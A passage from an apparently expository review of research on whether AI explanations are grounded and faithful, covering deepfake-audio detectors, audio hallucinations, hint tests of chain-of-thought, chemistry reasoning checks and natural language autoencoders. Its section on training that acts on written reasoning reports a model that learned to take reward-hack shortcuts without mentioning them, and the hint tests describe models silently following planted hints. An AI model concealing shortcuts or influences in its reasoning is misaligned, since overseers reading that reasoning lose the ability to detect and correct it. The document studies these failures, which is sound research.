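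The verdicts and explanations are the better test, and they improve only modestly. On the 2019 recordings, adding the model to the program made the verdicts less accurate. On the 2021 recordings, the program alone did worse than the model alone, probably because the telephone and internet-call systems changed the sound of genuine speech too, so it no longer matched the stored medians. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a stable reference for genuine speech.

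The explanations averaged only 2.03 and 1.36 out of 5, even though they were built around measured facts. Accurate explanations may have received low ratings because they cited different facts from the reference explanation. The program selects the largest deviations from genuine speech, while the reference explanation lists the features that triggered a rule.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*, trained a small model to compare an unknown recording with a genuine one, using written measurements of pitch, pauses and other features. When trained to write its reasoning first, the model correctly classified 98.4% of recordings from the 2019 collection, but only 50.0% (chance level) of those from a set with two newer synthesisers. Without the measurements, a version trained to write shorter reasoning gave every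 recording the same label.

Those results show that the measurements helped the model learn, but not that its explanations were grounded. A larger language model wrote the training explanations after being given the correct label and told to write as if it had not seen it. Like the reference explanations in XPlainVerse, they were therefore written to justify a verdict supplied in advance.

### Evidence from the wrong recording

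Wan and colleagues also tested what happens when the measurements are wrong. For 200 recordings from each test set, they gave the model no measurements, the correct measurements, or measurements from a different recording.

When the model was given another recording's measurements instead of the correct ones, its equal error rate was 30.3 points higher on the 2019 set and 18.1 points higher on the 2021 set, and both differences are too large to be chance. The rate was also higher than with no measurements, by about 19 points on the 2019 set and 27 points on the 2021 set. The model evidently relied on the numbers it received and did not detect that they contradicted the sound. An analyst who mixed up two files could therefore get a confident explanation that cites real measurements from the wrong recording.

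Correct measurements did not reliably improve verdicts. Compared with no measurements, they lowered the equal error rate by 11.1 points on the 2019 set but raised it by 9.0 points on the 2021 set, and neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. In the earlier test, where four models received the correct answers about the cue and its value, verdicts improved by at most 1.6 points in four of eight comparisons and worsened by up to 14.7 points in the other four.

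One possible reason is that the models don't know what the measurements mean. A spectral centroid of 2,445 Hz is useful only to someone who knows how genuine and fake speech differ on that feature, and under what conditions. Better measurements make an explanation easier to check, but the model's inference from them to a verdict can still be wrong.

Some measurements are also less reliable than others, and the system in *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) takes this into account. Two audio models describe a recording independently, and a text model checks their descriptions against the output of 25 acoustic tools ranked by reliability. The system won its track of the Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge, which graded the quality of reasoning but did not focus on fake speech.

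### Speech that is not there

Few people could estimate a spectral centroid by ear, so a model that fails to do so may still be able to hear ordinary sounds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a question in *HalluAudio* that any listener could answer. They play a recording without intelligible speech and ask, "What does the speaker say in the recording?"

Ten of the eleven models tested on speech answered fewer than 9% of these questions correctly. In one example, the recording contains only noise, but Phi-4-Multimodal output "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio output "Thank you for watching!" Both phrases probably come from online videos in the training data. GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash described a woman asking about a movie.

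These inventions resemble the descriptions of missing X-rays. Most of the models did little better when asked what a woman said in a recording with no female speaker, or what a man said in one with no male speaker. Kimi-Audio answered 82.6% of these questions correctly, but no other model got above 19%.

The percentages can't be read directly as rates of fabrication. Zhao and colleagues list Pengi's answer to the noise recording, "static", among the errors, although it is a fair description. Llama-Omni2 scored 99.9% on the noise questions, but in the published example it said it had no access to the recording, so it may have scored well by refusing to answer. The models Zhao and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

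Human listeners have also found invented details in explanations of fake speech. In a study by Chou and colleagues, 22 people with experience in audio analysis checked explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a simple prompt, 18.3% of 120 explanations contained invented content, compared with 10.0% when the model had to write evidence for both verdicts and then reconcile it. The samples are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When the prompt gave a fixed list of attributes, such as emotion, breathing and audio artefacts, about half the explanations contained invented content. After detecting one cue, the model tended to invent matching evidence for the other attributes.

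The largest group of invented details (37%) concerned intonation, pacing and general naturalness. A program can measure pitch and pauses, but a claim like "the delivery lacks natural warmth" is much harder to check.

### Using a detector's own evidence

A specialised detector often recognises fake speech better than a general audio model, but it outputs only a score. Attribution methods can estimate which moments and frequencies contributed most to that score. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to guide written explanations.

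The study used recordings in which only some segments are fake, so the correct time spans are known. An attribution method produces a heat map of the recording, and a vision-language model describes the highlighted areas. An audio language model then writes an explanation from the recording, with the description and a few important acoustic features as hints. It is instructed to give priority to the sound.

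Twenty people rated 600 explanations from 1 to 5. The average rating for how well audible evidence supported the explanation rose from 1.75 with the audio alone to 3.75 with all the hints from one detector. The time span the model named fell entirely inside a fake segment 49.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for audio alone.

The usual overlap score would not have shown this improvement. The audio-only version had the highest overlap, 0.27, because it marked long stretches that included the fake segments and a lot of genuine speech. The stricter test instead favors very short spans, which can easily fall inside a fake segment. Hints from one attribution method, LIME, raised the share of spans inside fake segments to 81.1%, but the overlap was only 0.16. A comparison with random short spans would show how much of the 81.1% is due to chance.

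Combining hints from three detectors made the explanations more specific, and raters chose them as the best most often. But only 29.5% of the time spans they cited fell inside a fake segment, a far lower share than with one detector. The raters knew that every recording was fake, which may have made them more willing to accept a detailed account of a flaw.

A model can also point to the right moment but misunderstand what it hears. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) silenced short parts of artificial sound scenes to find out which parts influenced five models' answers. The models were often sensitive to the relevant sounds but misinterpreted them, especially in questions about order and number.

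### A separate check for every statement

Xiao and Dang have their model, VeriSpoof, fill in fixed fields instead of writing free prose. Each kind of statement has its own check, which doesn't involve a language model. A program measures the speech's loudness, background noise level, frequency range and any clipping (distortion from a signal that is too loud). Logs record which noise or compression the researchers added. Labels show which segments are fake and what kind of system produced them.

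On 11 test sets of 500 recordings each, the version of the model trained on less data stated loudness correctly at least 95% of the time and the noise level 88% to 99% of the time. The standard for noise is lenient, because an answer counts as correct even if it is off by up to 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power. Statements about the frequency range were correct for only 64% to 91% of recordings. In one example, the model got the frequency range wrong but the fake segment and the verdict right, so a reader can see which part of the explanation failed.

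The model locates a single fake segment better than many short ones. The overlap between the segments it reported as fake and the actual fake segments was about 0.6 on two datasets with one or a few edits per recording, but only 0.25 and 0.31 on two datasets with many.

Writing the evidence first also improved some verdicts. On recordings with a few words replaced, VeriSpoof caught 99.6% of the fakes when it wrote its explanation first and 78.4% when it answered directly. Xiao and Dang had trained the model to call a recording fake if its explanation names at least one segment. When they reversed what the explanation said about the segments, using wording that the model had not seen in training, the verdict matched the reversed explanation 99.5% of the time. Without the training to base verdicts on the named segments, it matched 73.8% of the time.

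The checks are less complete outside a benchmark. An analyst with a suspicious voice message can measure its loudness and noise, but has no labels showing which segments are fake or which system produced them. The verdict depends on the stated segments, and it never changed when Xiao and Dang contradicted the statements about loudness, noise or other recording conditions. So the statements an analyst can verify independently don't affect the verdict.

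## Whether the stated reasons drove the answer: planted hints and chemical reasoning

VeriSpoof's statements about loudness were usually correct, but contradicting them never changed its verdict. To test whether stated reasons drove an answer, researchers can add a hint to the question, change a fact in the input, or edit the explanation, then run the model again.

### Planting a hint

A hint test checks whether a model admits to an influence that the researchers put there. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version:

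1. The model answers open-ended questions, and the researchers keep the ones it gets right.
2. They ask those questions again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

The result is an acknowledgement rate:

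acknowledgement rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model gets 200 questions right without a hint, switches to the hinted answer on 80 of them when a hint is added, and acknowledges the hint in 24 of those cases. Its acknowledgment rate is 24/80, or 30%. The rate excludes the 120 questions on which the model kept its answer, so it measures how often a model acknowledges being swayed, regardless of how often it is swayed. A model that switched only twice and acknowledged the hint once would score 50%.

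The switches are easier to interpret because the model had already given the right answer, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the error. The questions were also open-ended, so a model switching answers at random was less likely to land on the hinted one than if it had four options.

Turpin and colleagues proposed the original test in 2023, and a 2025 Anthropic study extended it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. More recent versions use different hints. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) adds "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure" to questions that the model previously got wrong, where X is the correct answer. The researchers wanted only cases where the model did not mention the hint, so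 they discarded any reasoning that did. As a result, they do not report how often models acknowledged the hint.

Rates from different papers are hard to compare because the hint may be right or wrong, and a mention may be identified by a keyword or by a judge's opinion. Where and how the hint is delivered also matters, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates.

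A hint test also covers only the influences that someone thought to plant. A model could report every hint and still, without saying so, fail each kitchen on Harbour Street because of its address. The paper on preference cues mentions a partial solution, a 2026 method by Arcuschin and colleagues that automatically searches for input details that change a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning.

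### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

One can object that an explanation is not false just because it omits a hint. Suppose a model fails to solve an equation, sees the hint "I think the answer is 12", tries 12 and finds a valid derivation. Every line of its reasoning is true and supports the answer. It omits the source of the idea, as most published proofs do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2025 argument by Levy and colleagues that written reasoning is best regarded as an "externalized computational state" and not as a message to a reader. That would make it something like rough working, which nobody expects to list its sources.

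This is a good objection to tests with correct hints, but it is much weaker against the test in *CRoS*, where the hint is wrong and the model had already found the right answer. No sound derivation of the wrong answer exists, so the reasoning must contain a mistake or fail to support its conclusion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same. The written reasoning therefore can't account for the change, and the hint must have affected the answer without going through it.

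The omission also matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to learn what influences a model. If the inspector's file contained a note that the landlord wanted the kitchen closed, and the note changed the verdict, an explanation that mentioned only the refrigerator's temperature would mislead the owner even if the temperature was accurate. A low acknowledgement rate is therefore good evidence that explanations leave out important influences, but showing that they are false requires further evidence about what they do contain.

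Hint tests may also make reasoning look less faithful than it generally is, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working through the problem. On harder tasks it may need the written steps, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

### Changing a fact in the input

Instead of adding a hint, researchers can change a fact that the explanation cites, such as the refrigerator's temperature in the inspector's note.

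An unchanged verdict does not always refute the stated reason. Suppose the food also had no date labels and the model treats either fault as enough to fail a kitchen. Correcting the temperature would then leave the verdict at "fail", although the temperature was a real reason. To detect this, a tester would have to correct each fault separately and both together. With ten stated reasons, testing every combination becomes impractical.

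Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built input edits into a system called FAX, in which a language model explains the decisions of another program. The program being explained plays Crafter, an open-world game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and meets monsters. FAX first drafts an explanation with the help of standard analysis tools, then checks the draft:

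1. It splits the draft into claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
2. It notes where each claim came from. Claims that rest on an unreliable tool or on the language model's general knowledge need a test.
3. It plans up to three tests per claim. For the pickaxe, it could remove the iron from the game state.
4. It runs the player on the edited state. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted. If the action changes as the claim predicts, the claim is corroborated, and if the result is ambiguous, it is inconclusive.
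5. It rewrites the explanation, keeping corroborated claims, dropping or correcting refuted ones, and omitting or hedging the rest.

To score an explanation, the researchers have a language model derive five predictions from it, such as "if the state changed like this, the player would do that". They then run the player and count the correct predictions. FAX averaged 0.46 over 41 scenarios. The best competing system, a dashboard that shows the output of several analysis tools, averaged 0.20. When Kim and colleagues replaced the tests with a general instruction to review the draft, the score was 0.18, so rewriting alone did not help. The explanations written without the tests were rated just as informative and fluent as those written with them.

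The score somewhat favors FAX, because both check claims by editing the game state. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also lacks a system that can query the player as often as FAX does without targeting particular claims. The 0.46 figure is not the share of true statements. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy.

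A further experiment shows how general knowledge can be mistaken for insight into a model. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the predictor scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and FAX scored 0.70. General knowledge is enough to guess that past crimes raise a predicted risk of reoffending. When Kim and colleagues retrained the reoffending predictor without the number of past crimes, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54, because its explanations described a sensible predictor and the retrained one no longer resembled it.

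### Editing the explanation

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to delete it or replace it with a false one, then have the model answer again from the altered text. If the answer changes, it depended on that text, as Cox and colleagues found when they planted mistakes in models' reasoning. If the answer stays the same, there are several possible explanations:

- The model took the fact from the input and did not need its own restatement.
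- The same reason appears elsewhere in the text in other words.
- The reason influenced later sentences, and those sentences are still there.
- The model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

Changed answers can also mislead, because a strange edit may confuse a model regardless of what the edited words meant. A good experiment therefore includes harmless edits, such as replacing words with synonyms, for comparison.

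Checking whether the edited claim was true in the first place is also laborious in most subjects. It is easier in chemistry, because a program can check whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms.

### Checking chemical claims with a program

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how grounded models' reasoning about molecules was and how much it influenced their answers. The study tested four open models on twelve tasks, such as finding the molecule that fits a description, describing a given molecule, and working out which starting materials would produce it.

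The models write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is written CC(=O)O. The C(=O)O part is a carboxylic acid group, one of the functional groups that largely determine how a molecule behaves. A model's reasoning typically mixes sentences about functional groups with fragments of SMILES.

The checker is an ordinary program, not a language model. It finds each functional group that the reasoning mentions, by name or synonym, and searches the relevant structures for the matching pattern of atoms. When the task is to find a molecule from a description, a group counts as fabricated only if it appears in none of the description, the model's answer and the correct molecule. This is more lenient than requiring groundedness in the input alone, because a claim passes even if it matches only the model's own wrong answer.

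Li and colleagues sort errors by where they occur and what they conflict with. Each response gets a score from 0 to 100 in four categories, and a weighted sum gives the overall hallucination score:

| Category | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reasoning | The reasoning contradicts itself | 0.15 |
| Intrinsic output | The answer is invalid or breaks a condition in the prompt | 0.25 |
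| Extrinsic reasoning | The reasoning names groups that none of the structures contain | 0.25 |
| Extrinsic output | The answer deviates from the correct molecule or the task's requirements | 0.35 |

Suppose a model finds exactly the right molecule, but one of the four groups it mentions is fabricated. The extrinsic reasoning score for this task is the fabricated share times 75, or 0.25 × 75 = 18.75. With no other errors, the overall score is 0.25 × 18.75, or about 4.7.

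The extrinsic reasoning score is the relevant one for groundedness. The overall score is a poor measure of explanations because 60% of its weight depends on the answer, so a model could improve it by giving better answers while inventing just as many groups. Also, if the program can't read the answer as a molecule, it leaves out both output categories and rescales the other two, so clean reasoning followed by an unreadable answer gets a perfect 0.

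Fabrication was common in every released model. Even the model with the lowest rate invented about one in seven of the chemical groups it mentioned. Chem-R, a model trained for chemistry, named at least one fabricated group in 35% of its responses when it had to find a molecule from a description. In one of these responses, it gave the correct molecule but reasoned about nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain.

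Chem-R's correct responses contained fabrications only somewhat less often than its incorrect ones. It found the exact molecule in 41% of cases, and about 31% of those responses contained a fabrication. By the same figures, so did about 37% of the incorrect responses. A chemist who trusted the reasoning because the answer was right would often be relying on invented evidence.

One of the researchers checked 257 of the claims the program extracted, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the program had parsed 249 (96.9%) correctly, but nobody counted the claims it missed. The program also ignores statements about reaction mechanisms and anything else its rules don't cover, so a response without a detected fabrication may still contain incorrect chemistry.

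### Which parts of the reasoning affect the molecule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the claims about functional groups affected the answers. They took responses with correct answers, replaced the group names in the reasoning with wrong ones and had the model write its answer again. Across 4,950 of Chem-R's responses, this made 7% of the answers wrong. Replacing the names with synonyms made the answer wrong in 2.3% of cases, so the false names had a small effect beyond that of editing the text.

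False names spoiled far more answers when they were in the input than when they were in the reasoning. On 669 responses with both results available, the rates were 41.3% for the input and 5.1% for the reasoning. Across the models and tasks in this comparison, the rates ranged from 16% to 78% for the input and from 1% to 11% for the reasoning.

One explanation is that the model simply reread the groups in the description. To check this, Li and colleagues separated claims that repeated the input from claims the model had worked out itself. They replaced one mention at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer. For both kinds of claim, the effect on that probability was close to zero.

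The reasoning as a whole still affected the answers. When the researchers swapped in the reasoning for a different molecule, about 30% of the correct answers became wrong. The SMILES fragments were probably the part that mattered. In responses that contained such a draft, replacing it with a valid but wrong structure changed 11.4% of Chem-R's answers from right to wrong, compared with 5.7% for false group names. Hiding the draft did less harm than falsifying it, which suggests that the model was following the false structure, not just missing the real one.

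Li and colleagues repeated the test on drafts that never included the complete molecule, to check whether a draft matters only because it already contains the finished answer. The share of spoiled answers was almost the same, at 11.5%.

They conclude that the reasoning works as an unreliable scratchpad, in which the readable claims are largely inert and the draft structures have some effect on the answer. This seems right for Chem-R, though the claims may have influenced the answer earlier by shaping the draft. After each edit, the model rewrote only its answer, with the rest of the reasoning still in place. If the sentence "it contains a carboxylic acid" had led the model to write C(=O)O in its draft, the draft would still contain C(=O)O after the sentence was changed. The experiment therefore shows only that the group names matter little once the draft exists. Testing whether they helped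 to shape the draft would require changing a name early on and letting the model write everything that follows.

The result also varies by model. ChemDFM-R, another chemistry model, wrote a SMILES draft in only 8% of its correct responses. In measurements of sensitivity to individual words, its answers appeared to depend most on the names of ring systems and the positions of groups, but Li and colleagues did not edit those separately.

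### Containing the answer, following it and causing it

Results about influence are easy to overstate, because an explanation can be connected with an answer in several ways:

- The explanation contains the answer. Someone who reads "the refrigerator was at 9 °C and the food had no labels" can guess that the verdict was "fail".
- The answer follows changes to the explanation. Give the model a text about a cold refrigerator and neat labels, and the verdict becomes "pass".
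- The explanation causes the answer. The model's internal processing of that text is what produces the verdict.

Many measures test only the first of these. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, trained a detector of AI-written text that explains its verdicts, and report that the explanations align strongly with the verdicts. The detector could also achieve this agreement by reaching a verdict first and then writing an explanation to match. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, use an even weaker "faithfulness" score. An explanation gets full marks if it shares enough keywords with the question, includes the answer, has consecutive steps with overlapping words and contains a term such as "because" or "therefore". Their small model averaged 4.32 out of 5, but this score doesn't measure how the model reached its answers.

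Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, show how much the levels can differ. They trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program could verify. They also attached a simple classifier to each model to predict the program's verdict from the activations over the explanation, and trained the model to make this prediction easier.

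Containing the answer was easy. On positions from the board game Go, the classifier predicted which of ten bands the winning chances fell into with 81.1% accuracy, compared with 25.1% without this training.

To test whether predictions follow the explanation, the researchers used mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean had accepted or rejected. They paired a valid proof with an explanation of why it fails, and an invalid one with an explanation of why it works. A classifier that read the activations over the explanation always predicted the verdict that the explanation supported. Because the classifier was an addition to the model, this result does not show that the model's own written verdict would change.

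Evidence that the explanation causes the answer came only from an artificial task. When the researchers replaced the activations over one explanation with those from another, the model's next claim changed accordingly in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the special training. The replacement worked only in the first layer. It had no effect in the last layer, because no later layer remained to carry the change to the claim.

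The most useful result is a failure in a task about computer code. The classifier recovered the right properties from the activations 98.6% of the time, but the explanations described other programs. For a routine that sorts a list by repeatedly finding its smallest element, the model gave the correct running time in its structured claim, but its prose read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a different running time. In a follow-up run, about 18% of the explanations stated the running time correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

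That failure is partly due to the training data, because Ananthula and Kumarappan had trained the model on explanations that did not match the code. Their narrower point still holds, that training that acts on a model's activations can make the right information present without making the model write it down. When they raised the weight of the classifier's part of the training by a factor of up to 10,000, the prose did not improve. A high score from this kind of classifier is therefore no reason to believe the text.

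### Training that acts on the written reasoning

If better activations don't produce better explanations, the alternative is to reward or penalise the text. Ordinary training for correct answers can't discourage invented claims, because two responses with the same answer earn the same reward whatever their reasoning contains. Li and colleagues therefore trained Chem-R further, rewarding a correct answer only if the checker found no fabricated groups.

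The share of fabricated groups fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss in performance. But the new model wrote the complete answer inside its reasoning more often, in 22% of responses, up from 14%. The checker accepts any group that appears in the model's answer, so Li and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut by choosing a structure early and then listing groups from it.

The claims also had less influence on the answers. In responses with a SMILES draft, false group names spoiled 1.8% of the new model's answers, down from 5.7%, while a false draft spoiled 31.9%, up from 11.4%. The comparison is loose because the two models' responses differ. Still, the result looks much like what Lee and colleagues found with pictures, where training made explanations more accurate but not more relevant to the decision. A chemist reading the new model's prose would find far fewer invented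 claims but learn no more about how the model arrived at the molecule.

Training on a model's written reasoning can also make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that applied training directly to this reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Google tracked "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

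During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

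In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that training on the reasoning caused the drop in hacking-related words. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the direction is what one would expect, since leaving out a sentence is easier than giving up a rewarded shortcut.

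## Explanations of a model's internal activations

A model's written reasoning can omit what actually influenced its answer, so some researchers try to read its internal state instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). These activations shape what the model writes next, but nobody can read them directly. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into English.

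An NLA's explanations are unusually hard to check. A person can compare an explanation of a contract with the contract, but can't look at the thousands of numbers in an activation and see whether they mean "a temperature comes next". The researchers therefore test the explanations indirectly, by having a second model try to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone.

### From numbers to words and back

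Suppose a model is reading the inspector's note about the Harbour Street kitchen and has reached the words "Refrigerator at". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, would proceed like this:

1. They record the activation at the word "at" from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
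2. A "verbaliser", which is a modified copy of the same model, receives the activation in place of a word and writes an explanation. It might write that the text is a hygiene report in short notes and that a temperature probably comes next.
3. A "reconstructor", a second copy without the later layers, reads the explanation and produces a new list of numbers. It sees neither the note nor the original activation.
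4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the new list closer to the original.

If *h* is the original activation, *z* the explanation and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between the two lists. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

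fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The fraction is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. If the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7. The trained NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A verbaliser that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense, so training begins with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3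 and 0.4. In early experiments without the summaries, the text from some NLAs became garbled even as their reconstructions improved.

The verbaliser also learns from the summaries what an explanation should sound like, although Claude writes them without seeing any activations. The prompt instructs Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it "deliberately leads the witness". An NLA may therefore write about a model's thoughts partly because it learned from Claude's guesses about them.

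### Why false sentences can rebuild an activation

The loss compares the original activation with the rebuilt one, so a sentence in an explanation lowers the loss if it helps the reconstructor produce a closer match, whether or not the sentence is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough to identify the activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

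A true and informative statement can also fail to reduce reconstruction error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is an arrow of length 1, equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that correctly describes the arrow as horizontal rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor still has to guess a single arrow. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

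No other guess does better in either case. The lowest possible average loss is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Opposite arrows cancel, so *μ* is zero with or without the word "horizontal".

The same arrows show how a false explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose the verbaliser writes "up" for right, "right" for up, "down" for left and "left" for down, and the reconstructor learns to reverse the swap. Every reconstruction is then exact, even though every explanation is false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that, in general, consistent relabelling of this kind does not change any reconstruction score, although it would mislead anyone who read the words in their ordinary sense.

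Real NLAs start from ordinary English, which makes such a complete swap unlikely. But Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA from deliberately implausible summaries. That NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

### Anthropic's analysis of the errors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the NLA's explanations into claims and compared each claim with the text Opus had read.

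Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a chronicle called the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, which the text did not mention. Most false claims were related to the text's subject in this way, but some were not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, shows an explanation of a rhyme about a rabbit. The explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the rhyme.

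The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims made at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims made at only one. Neighbouring activations probably hold much of the same information, whereas an invented detail can easily change from one explanation to the next. Checking for repetition would still miss an error that the verbaliser makes consistently.

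The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held only on average and were too noisy for judging a single claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the content of the activation, not to whether the claim is true. On this view, true claims matter more because they tend to be closest, and a false claim on the right subject still helps.

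Anthropic's researchers therefore read NLA explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

### Four released systems

Anthropic also released NLAs for several open-weight models. Lek and colleagues tested four of them, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the checker. It marked each claim about the source text as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Separately, and without seeing the text, it used the explanation to answer questions about the text's properties, such as its topic or tense, and to pick the true continuation from ten options. These are the results in per cent:

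| Model that the NLA explains | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 82.7 | 99.0 |

An explanation can be mostly wrong and still be informative. According to one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would still learn that the text is about someone's real name, which could well be enough to pick the right continuation.

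Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn about such details. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. An AI judge had to rank the true account first. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. The judge scored 12% with the NLA explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account described.

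### Flat or rising during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. One would expect training to reduce the share of false claims, since deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B) and found that the share of unsupported and contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved.

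The results of Lek and colleagues and of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues differ less than they seem to. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and a "confabulation index", but half of that index measures bad writing, such as unfinished or repetitive sentences. Writing faults increased by 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation, to about 1.5, which accounts for most of the rise in the index. The share of unsupported and contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to between 78% and 84%, so it must have been around two-thirds or higher before the reconstruction training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the writing got worse, and a rise of a few points in false claims might look roughly flat in noisy data.

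Any remaining difference could have several causes:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude models, while the reruns used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Among the released systems, the two for larger models had lower error rates.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries for Anthropic's NLAs, and a much smaller Qwen model wrote them for the reruns.
- Anthropic's measure during training covers claims that are verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also count unsupported ones.

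Training may also shift explanations from themes to details. Details are more often wrong but can still help the reconstructor, so the share of false claims could rise even as explanations become more informative. Lek and colleagues cite another study that found plausibility fell during training, so the rise in false claims is less likely to be a quirk of their reruns. Scoring the same NLA with both methods at several points in training would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in scoring methods.

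### Changing one claim at a time

Deleting a claim shortens the explanation, which could affect the reconstruction by itself. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead replaced single claims with false alternatives, as one might change "a kitchen in Leeds" to "a kitchen in York". For each claim *c*,

drop = score(original explanation) − score(explanation with *c* changed)

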